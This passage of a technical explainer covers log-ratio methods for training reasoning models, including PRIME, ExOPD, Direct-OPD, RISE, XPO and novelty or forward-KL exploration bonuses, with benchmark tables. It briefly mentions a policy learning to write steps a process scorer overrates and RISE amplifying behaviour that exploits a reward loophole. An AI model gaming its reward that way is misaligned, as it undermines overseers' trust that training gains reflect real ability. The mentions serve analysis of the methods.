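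Cui and colleagues report that PRIME, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved on the supervised fine-tuned model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. The finished model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, has a somewhat larger gain listed on its model card, from 32.2 before RL to 48.9 after. It outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with about a tenth of the training data. PRIME needed no separate data for its scorer, whereas the Qwen model relied on a 72B reward model and 618,000 reward examples.

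These gains are measured relative to the model before RL. Ordinary RL with only the final marks would also have improved that model, so we can't tell from these gains how much the token rewards contributed.

RL usually values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, so small errors in the step rewards accumulate. If a scorer overrates each of 100 tokens by 0.01, the total error is 1, as much as the reward for a correct answer. The policy can also learn to write the steps that the scorer overrates. For these reasons, a later method, PURE, transforms the step rewards before combining them with the reward for the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists other ways to avoid step labels, such as FreePRM, which gives steps provisional labels based on whether the final answer was correct.

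### Distillation as reinforcement learning

PRIME has to train its scorer, but if a stronger model already exists, its log-ratio can be used without that step. On-policy distillation, a common training method, already uses this log-ratio implicitly. The student model writes an answer, the stronger model (the teacher) assigns a probability to each token, and training reduces KL(p_student || p_teacher). The student therefore gets feedback on the text it actually produces, including what it writes after making a mistake.

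Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is a form of RL with a KL penalty. Take any third model as the reference, and add and subtract its log-probability. With averages over the student's own text,

-KL(p_student || p_teacher)
= average of [log p_teacher - log p_student]
= average of [log(p_teacher / p_ref) - log(p_student / p_ref)]
= average of log(p_teacher / p_ref) - KL(p_student || p_ref)

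This is the KL-penalised objective from the second section, with the teacher's log-ratio as the reward and β = 1. Matching the teacher therefore means maximising the log-ratio while staying close to the reference, with equal weight on both. The choice of reference makes no difference here because its log-probability cancels between the reward and the KL penalty.

In the four-token example, the student starts as a copy of the reference model, and the tuned model is the teacher. At first the average reward is -0.075 and the penalty is zero. Once the student matches the teacher, the average reward and the penalty are both 0.078, so the total is zero, the highest possible value. Raising the average reward further would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

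In practice, the exact gradient is simplified so that each token gets credit only for its own log-ratio, not for its effect on later tokens. A token's advantage is log p_teacher - log p_student, which shrinks as the two models become more alike. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the signal becomes uninformative if the models are too similar.

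### ExOPD: distillation past the teacher

Once distillation takes this form, we can change the weights. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by λ = 1 + w:

λ × average of log(p_teacher / p_ref) - KL(p_student || p_ref)

The best student for this objective satisfies

log p_student = log p_teacher + w (log p_teacher - log p_ref) + constant

which is the decoding rule from the previous section, applied to whole responses. Training with λ above 1, which Yang and colleagues call ExOPD, thus builds the guidance into the student's parameters. Values between 0 and 1 aim for a point between the reference and the teacher. In their experiments, such values gave intermediate accuracy and intermediate answer lengths.

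The advantage of a token is

λ log(p_teacher / p_ref) - log(p_student / p_ref)

Equation 14 in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the student away from the teacher. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the method themselves and give the sign shown above in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*.

With λ = 1.25, the target in the four-token example gives A a probability of 47%, B 49%, C 3% and D 1.7%. B overtakes A, as it did with w = 1, but D stays far below the 8.3% it had in that case. A small w can thus change which token is most probable without making rare tokens much more probable.

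In the first experiments, Yang and colleagues made two teachers by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO, one on mathematics and one on code. They then distilled each teacher into the original Qwen3-4B, which also served as the reference model. The mathematics average covers two AIME and two HMMT competitions, with 32 answers per problem, and the code average covers three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
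|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Teacher after 100 more RL steps | 46.9% | not reported |
| Extrapolating the teacher's parameters | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Plain distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| ExOPD (λ = 1.25) | 48.0% | 62.1% |

ExOPD took 50 training steps, so longer training doesn't explain its lead over the teacher. That lead was 4.7 points on AIME 2024 but between 0.4 and 1.5 on the other three competitions. Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 after comparing several values on these same benchmarks, which may have inflated this first result. They kept that value for all later experiments.

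With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable, and accuracy dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens with misleadingly high log-ratios. Answers also grew longer as λ increased, for reasons discussed in the section on drift.

The GRPO teachers were trained without a KL penalty, so interpreting their log-ratio as a reward relies on the looser argument in the second section about stopping RL early.

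ExOPD can also combine teachers. When it distilled the mathematics and code teachers into one student, the student averaged 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on code, both above the specialist teachers. Plain distillation gave 46.4% and 60.6%. Extrapolating the teachers' averaged parameters gave a slightly higher score than ExOPD on code, 62.6%, but a lower one on mathematics, 45.0%.

### Choosing the reference for a larger teacher

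Distillation more often goes from a large model to a smaller one. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the teacher and λ still at 1.25, ExOPD again beat plain distillation on the four mathematics competitions:

| Student | Before training | Imitating the teacher's text | Plain distillation | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 35.1% | 42.6% | 45.3% |

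Both students remained well below the teacher's 59.7%. The reference in these runs was the student's own starting checkpoint, which isn't the ideal choice. We can see why by rewriting the ExOPD objective as

w × average of log(p_teacher / p_ref) - KL(p_student || p_teacher)

The second term is plain distillation, and the reference appears only in the first, the extrapolation. If the reference is the student's start, the log-ratio in that term has two parts:

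log(p_teacher / p_student start) = log(p_teacher / p_teacher before RL) + log(p_teacher before RL / p_student start)

The first part is what the teacher learned from RL. The second is the difference between two models of different sizes, including the larger model's extra knowledge and its phrasing habits. Suppose a token has probability 0.6 under the teacher both before and after RL, and 0.2 under the student. The log-ratio against the student is 1.10, so extrapolation would push the token's probability above the teacher's, even though RL had no effect on that token. The log-ratio against the teacher's own pre-RL checkpoint is zero. Yang and colleagues call switching the reference to this checkpoint "reward correction".

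The researchers could not test the correction with the 30B teacher because its pre-RL checkpoint was unavailable. With their own 4B teachers and a 1.7B student, the correction improved ExOPD's averages on both mathematics and code. Training with it takes more compute because the reference is as large as the teacher.

Fang and colleagues independently tested ExOPD without reward correction. They set λ = 1.25, used the student model before training as the reference, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

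| Teacher | Student | Plain distillation | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| MiMo-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 44.4% |

ExOPD helped with all the Qwen3 teachers but lowered accuracy by more than six points with the MiMo teacher, which comes from a different family. The drop would make sense if the ratio reflects differences between the model families, but nobody has checked whether reward correction fixes it.

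Their token analysis supports this. In answers to mathematics problems, the absolute log-ratio between teacher and student averaged 1.23 at style tokens, such as discourse phrases and formatting, and 0.35 at mathematical tokens. Extrapolating from the wrong reference exaggerates these differences in style.

### Direct-OPD: transferring only the teacher's shift

Plain distillation can make the student worse if the teacher is weaker. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) distilled JustRL-1.5B, an RL-trained model that solves 51.3% of AIME 2024, into R1-Distill-7B. The larger model's accuracy fell from 56.7% to about 50% because it also copied the teacher's limitations.

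Their remedy, Direct-OPD, uses only the change that RL made in the small model:

average of log(p_teacher / p_teacher before RL) - α KL(p_student || p_student start)

Here the reward and the penalty have different references. The small pair supplies the log-ratio, while the penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point. The optimum is

log p_student = log p_student start + (1/α) log(p_teacher / p_teacher before RL) + constant

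which is the rule for proxy tuning, with the multiplier a equal to 1/α. Direct-OPD trains the large model toward the distribution that proxy tuning would sample from, so the two small models are no longer necessary afterwards.

During training, the student writes answers of up to about 2,000 tokens. At each position, both small models score the student's most probable candidate tokens. Training then raises or lowers each candidate's probability according to its log-ratio, weighted by the probability the student gives it. No program checks the answers. The scale of the log-ratio depends on how the small model was trained and is usually unknown, so the method adjusts α during training, increasing it when the average reward is positive and reducing it when the average is negative.

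With the shift from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B, all three students improved:

| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% to 58.3% | 36.8% to 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% to 77.6% | 65.6% to 68.8% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% to 63.1% | 40.5% to 48.8% |

The last two students were already better than the teacher, so imitation can't explain their gains. A second teacher pair, trained on different data, produced similar improvements in two of the students.

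The transfer took about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, but this excludes the RL that created the teacher, so the full time saving applies only when a suitable pair of models already exists. In a comparison that included that RL, 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and then transferring the shift therefore took roughly half as long as direct RL on the large one. It was also more accurate at comparable elapsed times, except when the transfer used a checkpoint from only 300 steps.

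A high reward was not a reliable sign of progress. Training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens moved Qwen3-1.7B further in the teacher's direction than training on up to 2,000, but gave lower average accuracy on the two AIME sets (45.6% versus 48.8%). Feng and colleagues suspect that the small models' ratio becomes unreliable late in a long answer, where the text no longer resembles their own. The best penalty strength also varied from pair to pair. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), which builds on the method, uses the DPO identity only as motivation and does not assume that the teacher's RL reached the optimum.

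*Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) found that training at most positions is unnecessary. As with token D in the first section, a log-ratio can be high when the change hardly affects what the teacher writes. The improved method trains only at the 10% of positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the teacher and its reference is highest. It beat full Direct-OPD in seven of eight teacher–student settings and tied in the eighth. Training only at low-divergence positions could harm the student.

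### RISE: a model as its own teacher

During an RL run, the model and one of its earlier checkpoints also form a pair. Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, extrapolate the latest change and use the result as the teacher. Each round has two phases:

1. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and GRPO updates the model in the usual way.
2. The method computes log p_target = log p_updated + w (log p_updated - log p_anchor) + constant, where the anchor is an earlier version of the model. It then trains the updated model to match this target on the same answers.

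In the paper, β stands for 1 + w. The guidance strength starts at 0.2 and falls steadily to zero by the end of training. To save memory, the method computes the target only for the 100 most probable tokens and combines the rest into a single remainder. A second version extrapolates the parameters instead of the log-probabilities.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The second results column shows GRPO with twice as many updates on the same answers, which matches the two training phases of RISE.

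| Model | GRPO | GRPO, double updates | RISE, log-probabilities | RISE, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 60.5% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 47.3% | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| OLMo3-7B | 47.6% | not reported | 56.4% | 53.7% |

Extra updates explain only a small part of the gain. The advantage over GRPO also held across three random seeds for both Qwen3 models, with accuracy varying by less than half a point. RISE needs no additional answers, but it took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as GRPO. On code, it learned faster than GRPO but ended at about the same accuracy.

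The choice of anchor mattered as much as the extrapolation. For Qwen3-1.7B, using the previous checkpoint gave 46.2%, while an anchor that moved a tenth of the way toward the new model each round gave 50.2%. A slow anchor averages out the noise of single updates. For OLMo3-7B, the previous checkpoint was better, giving 56.4% compared with 50.1% for the slow anchor, perhaps because the model's individual updates were already large and consistent.

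Li, Yavuz and Joty also tried using the extrapolated parameters without the distillation phase. Accuracy was almost the same as with GRPO, at 60.3% for the 8B model and 45.6% for the 1.7B model. Distillation evidently works better, moving the model toward the target one token distribution at a time and keeping it close to the updated checkpoint.

Their test on saved GRPO checkpoints of Qwen3-1.7B shows why w has to decrease. They extrapolated the parameters from the starting model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. At step 50, w = 1 raised accuracy by 7.3 points. At step 100 it lowered accuracy by 15 points, and at step 200 even w = 0.5 lowered it by 7.7. Values up to 0.2 never reduced accuracy. As the model approaches its best performance, there is less room to improve by moving further in the same direction.

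### When the ratio is the only reward

RISE needs its first phase, in which a program checks the answers. Without that phase, the method kept extrapolating changes caused by its own distillation. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 2.4% within 60 steps, and answers grew until they hit the 8,000-token limit. If the program's reward has a loophole, RISE would also amplify any behavior that exploits it.

Fang and colleagues saw a different collapse when they rewarded a student with its own log-ratio against its pretrained base. Accuracy dropped to zero on all six benchmarks, and answers were about six tokens long. This happened because the reward, averaged over the student's own text, is KL(p_student || p_base), so training pushes the student further from the base in whatever direction it has already moved. Each round strengthens the accidental changes of the last one, whether or not the answers are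 right.

Fang and colleagues prevented this with an outside check on direction. They subtracted the average at each position from both the token's reward and the teacher's log-ratio against the student, and kept the reward only where the two had the same sign. The student's own change then sets the size of the update, and the teacher determines only whether it is applied. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, this reached 52.6%, compared with 47.1% for ExOPD and 42.9% for plain distillation. With the 30B teacher, the 8B student scored 76.1%, slightly more than the teacher's 73.8%.

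## Using the ratio to explore

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model writes. Suppose a model finds the right approach to a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples eight answers to each problem. Fewer than one group in a thousand will contain a correct answer, and the rest provide no training signal for GRPO. On problems the model can already solve, training mostly reinforces its usual approach, and alternatives become rarer. Lee and colleagues write that RLVR reliably improves accuracy with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but often brings no comparable gain in pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. The section on judging reasoning covers whether RL can extend what the base model can solve.

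An exploration bonus is an extra reward for answers the model would otherwise rarely try. Such a bonus can be computed from the log-ratio, but using the log-ratio can also discourage those answers.

### Two bonuses with opposite effects

Suppose training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, and we add c times each response's log-ratio to the reward. Averaged over the tuned model's own text, the log-ratio is KL(p_tuned || p_ref), so the objective becomes

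average reward - (β - c) KL(p_tuned || p_ref)

When c is smaller than β, the bonus cancels only part of the penalty. If c is larger than β, the model earns reward for drifting from the reference in any direction. The collapse that Fang and colleagues saw, described in the previous section, is the extreme case where there is no other reward.

The alternative is to reward surprisal under the reference, -log p_ref. Adding c times this value changes the optimal model to

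p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 - c/β) exp(r(y)/β)

With c = β/2, the exponent on p_ref is one half. If the reference generates one correct answer 10,000 times as often as another, the optimal model generates the first only 100 times as often. Among answers with equal reward, the reference has no effect on relative probabilities when c = β, and the answer least likely under the reference gets the highest probability when c is larger.

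The four-token example shows how the two bonuses differ:

| Token | p_ref | p_tuned | Bonus for log-ratio | Bonus for reference surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | -0.18 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.04 | -0.91 | 2.31 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 6.91 |

The two bonuses have opposite effects on token C, which training has been making less probable. The log-ratio bonus would speed up this decline, while the surprisal bonus would help keep C in use. Both bonuses rank D first, even if D is nonsense, so both need a separate check on quality. The surprisal bonus also doesn't prevent drift from the reference. Its average over the tuned model's text is KL(p_tuned || p_ref) plus the tuned model's entropy, so it rewards distance from the reference as well as variety.

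### XPO: optimism about untried responses

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds deliberate exploration to online DPO, which collects new preferences during training. In each round of online DPO, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and DPO trains on all the pairs collected so far. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because new responses appear only by chance.

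Passive exploration can provably fail even when only two responses are possible. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best attainable value for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, and that chance doesn't shrink as β does. This happens because the reference model produces the better response so rarely that the judge may never see it. The formula gives about 6 rounds for β = 0.05 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01.

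Their method, XPO, changes the loop in two places:

1. The current model writes one response and the reference model writes the other.
2. The judge picks the better one, and the pair joins the data.
3. Training minimises the DPO loss on all pairs plus α times the sum of log p_tuned over every response the reference has written so far.

The extra term in step 3 lowers the probability of responses that the reference tends to generate. Suppose the only possible responses are a and b, and the reference generates b one time in a million. The first pair will almost certainly be two copies of a. The DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 for every model, because the two implicit rewards cancel, so online DPO leaves the model unchanged and it generates a again. In XPO, the extra term still depends on the model, and it falls as a becomes less probable. The next model therefore gives b more probability,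 and the judge soon compares a with b. If b is worse, the DPO loss lowers its probability again.

The identity behind DPO explains why Xie and colleagues call this optimism. At the optimum, r - β log(p*/p_ref) equals β log Z, the highest value that the KL-penalised objective can reach for the prompt. For a response sampled from the reference model, r doesn't depend on the tuned model, so lowering log p_tuned raises the attainable value that the tuned model implies. Among models that fit the recorded preferences about equally well, the extra term favours the one that implies the highest rewards for untried responses. Sampling from that model then yields either a high reward or a label that corrects the overestimate.

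Their main theorem bounds how far the best model from T rounds can fall short of the optimum. With high probability, and ignoring logarithms of T, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(V + R) × exp(2R) × √(C × log N / T)

Here R is the largest possible reward, V/β is the largest possible absolute value of the log-ratio, and N is the number of candidate models. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labelled pairs. C, the coverability, measures how well a single fixed distribution could cover the responses of every candidate model. In the example with a and b, a distribution that gives each equal probability covers both, so C is at most 2, however rarely the reference produces b. Guarantees for passive exploration depend instead on how well the reference covers good responses, which can add a factor as large as exp(V/β).

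The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the candidates include the exact optimum, and that training finds the true minimum of the loss in every round. The extra term makes this loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most. C could be enormous for long responses, since the general limits they give for it are exponential. The result explains why XPO can need far fewer labels than online DPO but doesn't predict how many a real language model would need.

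The experiments are preliminary. Xie and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 model for three rounds with a preference model as the judge. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same training without the extra term. They caution that win rates on these chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than either gain. On GSM8K, XPO scored 76.0%, compared with 72.9% without the extra term.

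### When an optimism bonus changes nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object that some bonuses of this kind don't produce optimism at all. Their target is a bonus in the training of a reward model. The reward r has to fit the recorded preferences and also make the best attainable value as high as possible:

loss = preference loss(r) - κ max_p [average of r under p - β KL(p || p_ref)]

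Their Lemma 3.1 states that this bonus leaves the resulting set of models unchanged. The proof takes three steps:

1. The maximum has the closed form β log Z, where Z = Σ_y p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), as in the derivation of DPO.
2. The model trained on r has a log-ratio of r/β up to a constant, so we can write r as β log(p/p_ref).
3. With this r, Z = Σ_y p_ref(y) × p(y)/p_ref(y) = Σ_y p(y) = 1. The bonus is β log 1 = 0, and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

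We can also see the problem without the algebra. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt raises the bonus without changing the preference loss or the resulting model. The total loss therefore falls when r overrates all responses equally, and nothing directs the model toward untried ones.

Fixing that constant removes the problem. If the rewards must average zero over the reference model's responses, then β log Z equals β KL(p_ref || p_tuned). Raising it means lowering log p_tuned on text from the reference model, which is what XPO's extra term does.

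This affects which methods the lemma applies to. Li and colleagues use it to criticize the theory behind SELM and VPO, two methods published just before XPO. But SELM subtracts the reward of a reference response, which fixes the constant and leaves the same term as in XPO. VPO assumes that rewards average zero under a special calibration distribution, but its implementation substitutes rejected responses, which don't meet that condition. Li and colleagues accept in an appendix that the losses these methods actually use are effective. The lemma doesn't apply to XPO because XPO's derivation starts from the identity for single responses, and they count its extra term as a special case of their own framework. The lemma therefore rules out the unadjusted bonus, a narrower result than the abstract's criticism of existing methods suggests.

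With other measures of distance in place of KL(p || p_ref), the unadjusted bonus discourages exploration. If the penalty is KL(p_ref || p), for example, the bonus becomes the average of log(p_tuned/p_ref) over the reference's responses. This average is largest when the two models are identical, so the bonus rewards staying close to the reference. Li and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of divergences.

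To repair this, Li and colleagues require the bonus to raise a response's probability less the more often earlier models have written that response. They use the reference model as a stand-in for those earlier models. For KL-penalised training, three bonuses that meet this condition are the averages of -p, 1/p and arctanh(1 - p) over the reference's responses, where p is the tuned model's probability of a response. All three increase as p falls, like XPO's -log p. To avoid suppressing good answers, they apply the bonus only to rejected responses. DPO already makes those less probable, so part of any gain may come from suppressing bad answers more strongly rather than from exploration.

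The table compares the methods over three rounds of training on chat prompts. It gives each method's win rate against the starting model, as scored by a reward model.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Unadjusted bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| The three new bonuses | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

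The unadjusted bonus matches DPO, as follows from the lemma. The new bonuses did best, but by small margins. The tuned models wrote more responses that are improbable under the reference model, but the wording hardly became more varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.842 with DPO and between 0.842 and 0.845 with the bonuses.

In a second experiment, more relevant to reasoning, Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, and trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, plain DPO solved 57.8% of OlympiadBench and 23.2% of AIME 2025. The new bonuses raised these scores to 64.6–65.8% and 28.2–29.5%. The gains are larger where the reference rarely finds the answer, as the theory predicts. The comparison didn't include XPO, so we can't tell whether the new formulas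 improve on its simpler term.

### A novelty bonus for correct answers

When a program can check answers, a more direct approach is to give extra reward only to correct answers to which the reference assigns low probability. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tried this with a 7B OLMo 3 model. They fine-tuned it on solutions to logic puzzles, then trained it on the same kinds of puzzle with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Neither stage included mathematics, which they kept for testing. They used the checkpoint from the end of fine-tuning as the reference and never updated it.

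They compute the bonus as follows:

1. Run each answer through the reference and record -log p_ref for every token.
2. Average the 100 highest values. This is the answer's novelty score.
3. Among the correct answers to the same puzzle, subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, then limit the result to between -2 and 2.
4. Add 0.1 times the result to the reward of each correct answer. Wrong answers get no bonus.

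For instance, if three correct answers score 2.0, 2.5 and 3.6, their rewards change by about -0.10, -0.03 and +0.13. The reward for the most familiar answer falls slightly, and no adjustment exceeds 0.2.

The answers were about 25,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens were highly predictable, so a plain average over all tokens barely differed between answers. Using only the top 100 tokens made the differences 10 to 15 times as large. But surprising tokens are often just rare wording, as Lee and colleagues found. The correctness check excludes nonsense that leads to a wrong answer, but an oddly worded version of the usual solution can still earn the bonus.

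Freezing the reference means an answer keeps the same novelty score throughout training. If the current model did the scoring, the standard of novelty would change with every update, and Maniparambil and colleagues argue that the pressure toward variety would weaken over time. The risk with a frozen reference is that the trained model keeps drifting, since text can always become more surprising to a fixed model. Standardising within the group limits this somewhat, because an approach that all the answers share earns nothing extra.

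The bonus raised pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult competition problems, but had little effect on accuracy with one attempt:

| Model | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| GSPO | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| GSPO with novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

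The seven-point gain is uncertain. The two RL models solved 20 of the same hard problems. The novelty model solved another 16 that plain GSPO did not, and by subtraction plain GSPO solved nine that the novelty model did not. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 25 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The result also comes from one run per method, and the novelty model's checkpoint was the one with the best mathematics scores. Effects on the training puzzles were mixed. At that checkpoint, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.7% on Pattern puzzles but fell from 79.5% to 46.0% on Bridges puzzles.

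Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's ability to abandon a failing approach. They trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning and found that plain GSPO cut backtracking on the hard problems by 80% and tentative hypotheses by 70%. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and tentative hypotheses to about 60% of their earlier level. On the 16 problems that only the novelty model solved, characteristic recovery patterns were more common in successful attempts (3 of 24) than in failed ones (8 of 488). But 21 of the successes had none, so most of the gain must have another explanation.

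The bonus also can't help with a problem until the model has solved it. If no answer in the group is correct, there is nothing to reward, and if only one is correct, there are no other correct answers to compare it with. The bonus preserves different ways of solving a problem, whereas XPO's term also applies before the model has produced a good answer.

### Forward KL and a reweighted reference

Exploration can also come from changing the penalty. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, blame the usual reverse KL, KL(p_tuned || p_ref), for confining RL to what the base model already does. Their method, RAPO, replaces it with the forward KL and adds an entropy bonus:

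average reward - a KL(p_ref || p_tuned) + b H(p_tuned)

With a reverse KL penalty of weight a, the optimal model is proportional to p_ref exp(r/a), so any response to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward r. Adding an entropy term doesn't change this, because the exponent on p_ref changes but stays positive. The forward KL instead averages over the reference's responses, so a response the reference never writes adds nothing to the penalty. An entropy term of weight b then gives such responses a probability proportional to exp(r/b).

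The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't explain what limits real training. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, and the penalty in these experiments had a strength of only 0.001. At that strength, the optimum under reverse KL favours a correct answer over a wrong one by an extra factor of exp(1000), or about 10^434, which would outweigh almost any difference in their probabilities under the reference model. The model doesn't reach that optimum because it never samples the correct answer, and changing the penalty doesn't directly fix this. At any penalty strength, however, the reverse KL optimum keeps the relative probability of two correct answers the same as under the reference model, so a rare method stays rare compared with a common one.

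RAPO penalises the forward KL, KL(p_ref || p_tuned), while XPO adds a term that rewards it. XPO can do this because DPO already includes a reverse KL penalty that holds the model near the reference. The added term pushes against that penalty and encourages the model to move away from responses the reference would write. RAPO has no reverse KL penalty, and its forward KL penalty encourages the model to keep all the reference's responses while adding others.

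RAPO's second change flattens the reference where answers fail. It raises the reference's token probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. One version uses the power 1/(2.2 - r), which is 0.83 for a correct answer and 0.45 for a wrong one. In the four-token example, this gives:

| Token | Original reference | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
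| A | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| C | 9.9% | 12% | 20% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The penalty thus constrains the model less to its earlier behavior on problems where that behavior failed. However, a real vocabulary has a much longer tail than four tokens. If 150,000 tokens each have a probability of one in ten billion and a single token has nearly all the rest, raising the probabilities to the power 0.45 and renormalizing would move about four fifths of the probability to the tail.

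Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@1024. "RAPO-light" uses the forward KL without the reweighting.

| Method | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| RAPO-light | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
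| RAPO | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

The headline gains are based on the better of the two versions in each column. Each version alone beat GRPO in three of the four columns and lost in the other. Each test has 30 problems or fewer, so neither version is clearly better than the other. Deng and colleagues note that the advantage over GRPO shrinks when the model has only a few attempts.

Lee and colleagues tested the forward KL independently with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over three mathematics benchmarks and five seeds:

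| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| SAGE, entropy guide | 28.4% | 72.9% |

The forward KL slightly improved coverage with many attempts but did not improve single-attempt results. Dropping the penalty raised rewards in training but worsened test results, a sign of overfitting to the reward. SAGE, the paper's own method, keeps the reverse KL and multiplies the reference by a guide function, which in this case gives extra weight to answers that pass through high-entropy positions. It scored best on both measures. A guide based on surprisal did worse, at 25.2% and 71.8%, and one made of random noise reached 26.7% and 72.2%, so choosing the right signal adds at most a point or two.

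### Exploring while generating

The same ratio can make a set of answers more varied without training the main model. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel and use the decoding rule from the section on steering, with a small network in place of the reference. During generation, the network learns to predict the model's last-layer representation from its first-layer one, and the model's output layer turns this prediction into token probabilities. The prediction is accurate where the answers so far have followed similar reasoning, so the log-ratio is close to zero. If a continuation departs from that reasoning, the ratio is larger, and guidance favours tokens that have a higher probability under the model than under the network's prediction. The reference has to keep changing because the aim is to avoid repeating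 reasoning that has just appeared in the other answers.

Zeng and colleagues report a pass@16 of 31.7% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, compared with 30.3% for ordinary sampling. The guidance strength w needs careful tuning, since pass@64 was 40.0% with w = 0.1, 46.7% with w = 0.25 and 30.0% with w = 0.5. The small network reduced generation speed by less than 5%, so the method adds far less overhead than running a second full model.

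### Matching the bonus to the purpose

A practical way to choose is to sample a few dozen answers per problem from the starting checkpoint and count the correct ones. If most problems have several correct answers that all use the same method, the frozen-reference bonus is the natural choice, since it can reward correct answers that use other methods without rewarding mistakes. If most problems have no correct answers, that bonus has nothing to reward. A term like XPO's still applies, because it moves probability away from the reference's usual failures, but the evidence that it helps with reasoning comes from problems the reference could sometimes solve.

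These bonuses help less when a model gets only one attempt per problem. The novelty bonus and the forward KL left pass@1 almost unchanged, and only SAGE's entropy guide improved it. Amplifying what training already favours, as ExOPD does with a teacher's log-ratio, is better suited to single attempts. Rewarding a model for its own log-ratio is the riskiest option, and it needs an outside check on every answer so that drift isn't mistaken for progress.

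## Amplifying the ratio to find rare unwanted behaviour

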